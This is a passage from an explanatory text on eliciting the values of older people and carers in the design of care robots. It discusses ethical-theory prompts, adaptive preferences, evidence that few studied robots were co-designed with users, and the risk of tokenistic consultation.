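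| Theory | What students considered | Ideas about values or virtues | What they mostly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | All the consequences of widespread use | 583 | Means to an end, such as efficiency (47.3%), and things good in themselves, such as health (46.7%) |
| Virtue ethics | Effects on people's character | 386 | Virtues, such as patience (66.3%) |
| Deontology | Personal principles they would want as universal law | 295 | Things good in themselves, such as equality (56.9%) |

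When students thought about consequences, they often named familiar values such as health, privacy and productivity. They also considered whether older and disabled people could use the telemedicine platform. When asked about character, they suggested that patients might become more committed to looking after their health, and doctors more considerate. When they thought about universal principles, they raised freedom, equality and the fear of losing human contact, which they mentioned less often under the other two theories.

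The questions themselves produced some of these differences, since students who are asked which virtues a product might encourage will name virtues. The question about principles always came last, so students may have been tired by then or reluctant to repeat themselves. Because every student used all three theories, the experiment can't show how many of the values they would have found without any. Even with the theories, they overlooked a good deal. Only about a tenth of their ideas concerned social values, and they hardly mentioned the environment.

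An interviewer in the care home could ask the same three questions. When asked what would happen if every room had a fall robot, people might mention shorter waits or more false alarms. When asked what the robot would do to people's character, a carer might say she would become less patient. When asked which principle everyone should follow, a resident might say that nobody should enter a room uninvited. The questions would give the home more to discuss, but the answers would still be reports of what people value. The experiment didn't test whether a theory can settle a conflict between those answers.

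### Wants that have adapted to poor care

People may also have learned to want too little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has stopped wanting what she can't have. One older person in the Swiss project said of the humanoid robot Pepper that it is "always better to have a nice Pepper than an unpleasant person", and complained that many people in nursing homes work there only for the money. This could be taken as a preference for robots, which supports buying them, or as a complaint about staff, which supports finding better carers.

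The person who saw blood-pressure checks as precious human contact may be another example. Someone who wants company may defend the checks because they are the only company available. If so, a designer who preserved the checks would have overlooked the wish for company behind them. The nursing-home resident who told Tian and colleagues that she never rang her bell is harder to interpret. She may believe in taking responsibility for herself, or she may have learned that ringing annoys the staff.

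Designers can use this objection to dismiss any answer they dislike. Everyone's wants adapt to some extent, and a woman who has come to terms with using a wheelchair isn't mistaken about her own life. Older people are not always resigned, either. *Designing technologies with older adults* reports that older participants often challenged simplistic technological solutions and made the researchers question the values built into their designs.

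Some designers use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach and look at what people are able to do and be, not only whether they are satisfied. They can then discover that a contented resident hasn't been outdoors since spring. This doesn't settle whether she should go out, because she may be able to go whenever she likes and prefer to stay inside.

An interviewer can test for adaptation by changing the options. She might ask, "If a carer you like could always come within two minutes, would you still want the robot?" A resident who says no wants the robot because of the staffing. The home should respect her wish while staffing stays the same, but it can't cite her as someone who prefers robots when it decides how many carers to employ.

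### Whether the answers changed anything

A care home can ask the right people good questions and still buy a product designed without their answers. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues checked whether target users had helped to design the robots in their 39 studies. They hadn't in 27 studies, of which 17 used off-the-shelf robots and 10 used robots whose developers had started from a technology instead of a need. In seven studies, researchers had asked users what they thought of an existing concept before developing it, and four reports were unclear. Only one study used a robot, Hobbit, that researchers had fully co-designed with target users. The users took part in two workshops, with activities such as picture associations and prototyping, before the researchers tested the robot in people's homes.

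The count means that most of what the reviewed studies report about living with robots concerns robots that their users had no part in designing. However, the review covers only journal articles about robots that people used at home for health or care, so it leaves out co-design projects that didn't reach home use. Researchers who buy a finished robot to test whether it relieves loneliness also aren't claiming that users designed it.

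Although the Hobbit robot was co-designed, it was large and had difficulty getting around small and cluttered homes, which disappointed users and made them less willing to adopt it. Perhaps nobody at the workshops mentioned the size of their rooms, or perhaps somebody did and the engineers couldn't make the robot any smaller. Only a record of what people said and what happened to each suggestion would show which explanation is right.

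Records that trace a feature in daily use back to a resident's words are hard to find. The number of times the Korean robot Dori may ask comes from a survey of caregivers and medical staff, not residents. The interviewee who prompted a new rule for the rehabilitation robot was an academic. A Dutch nurse's remark led directly to a new title, but for a value card rather than a care system.

Felber and colleagues describe a more encouraging case, a night-time monitoring system for people with dementia that Schikhof and colleagues developed with value sensitive design. Professional carers accepted it quickly and protested when it was removed at the end of the project. Their reaction is good evidence that the system served the carers, but not that it served the residents. It also doesn't show which features came from anything the carers had said. *Personal Narratives in Technology Design* reports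 a year-long co-design process with 28 older adults, whose stories the researchers treated as data. A year gives participants more chances to influence a design than two workshops do, but the length of the process doesn't show how much influence they had.

Sometimes the developer asks too late, after the product's basic design has been chosen. A carer in a nursing home in Suzhou, in eastern China, told Li about a company that had brought in a robot for staff to try. The robot dealt with residents' urination and defecation, but they had to lie still in a particular position while it rubbed against their skin. The staff ended up doing the work themselves.

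In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people, and classed consultation without power over the result as tokenism. In care, an example would be a supplier that holds workshops, changes nothing, and advertises its robot as "designed with older people". This can be worse than not consulting anyone if it stops relatives and inspectors from asking questions.

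A supplier can fairly say that nobody can build everything people ask for, and that a request turned down for a good reason was still taken seriously. Cost may be a good reason, but it needs scrutiny. Felber and colleagues cite research showing that economic values still took priority over conflicting values in responsible innovation, an approach meant to look beyond economic goals.

If the supplier would have built the same robot had the participants said the opposite, their participation can't justify it. To make this easier to check, a supplier or a home can keep a table that lists each statement, the feature it led to or the reason for rejecting it, and who decided. For the fall robot, one row would link "ask me before you call anyone" to the question the robot asks and the seconds it waits. The manager could show the table to the new resident's son, so he could see how earlier residents'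 answers had shaped the robot and that his mother hadn't been asked yet.
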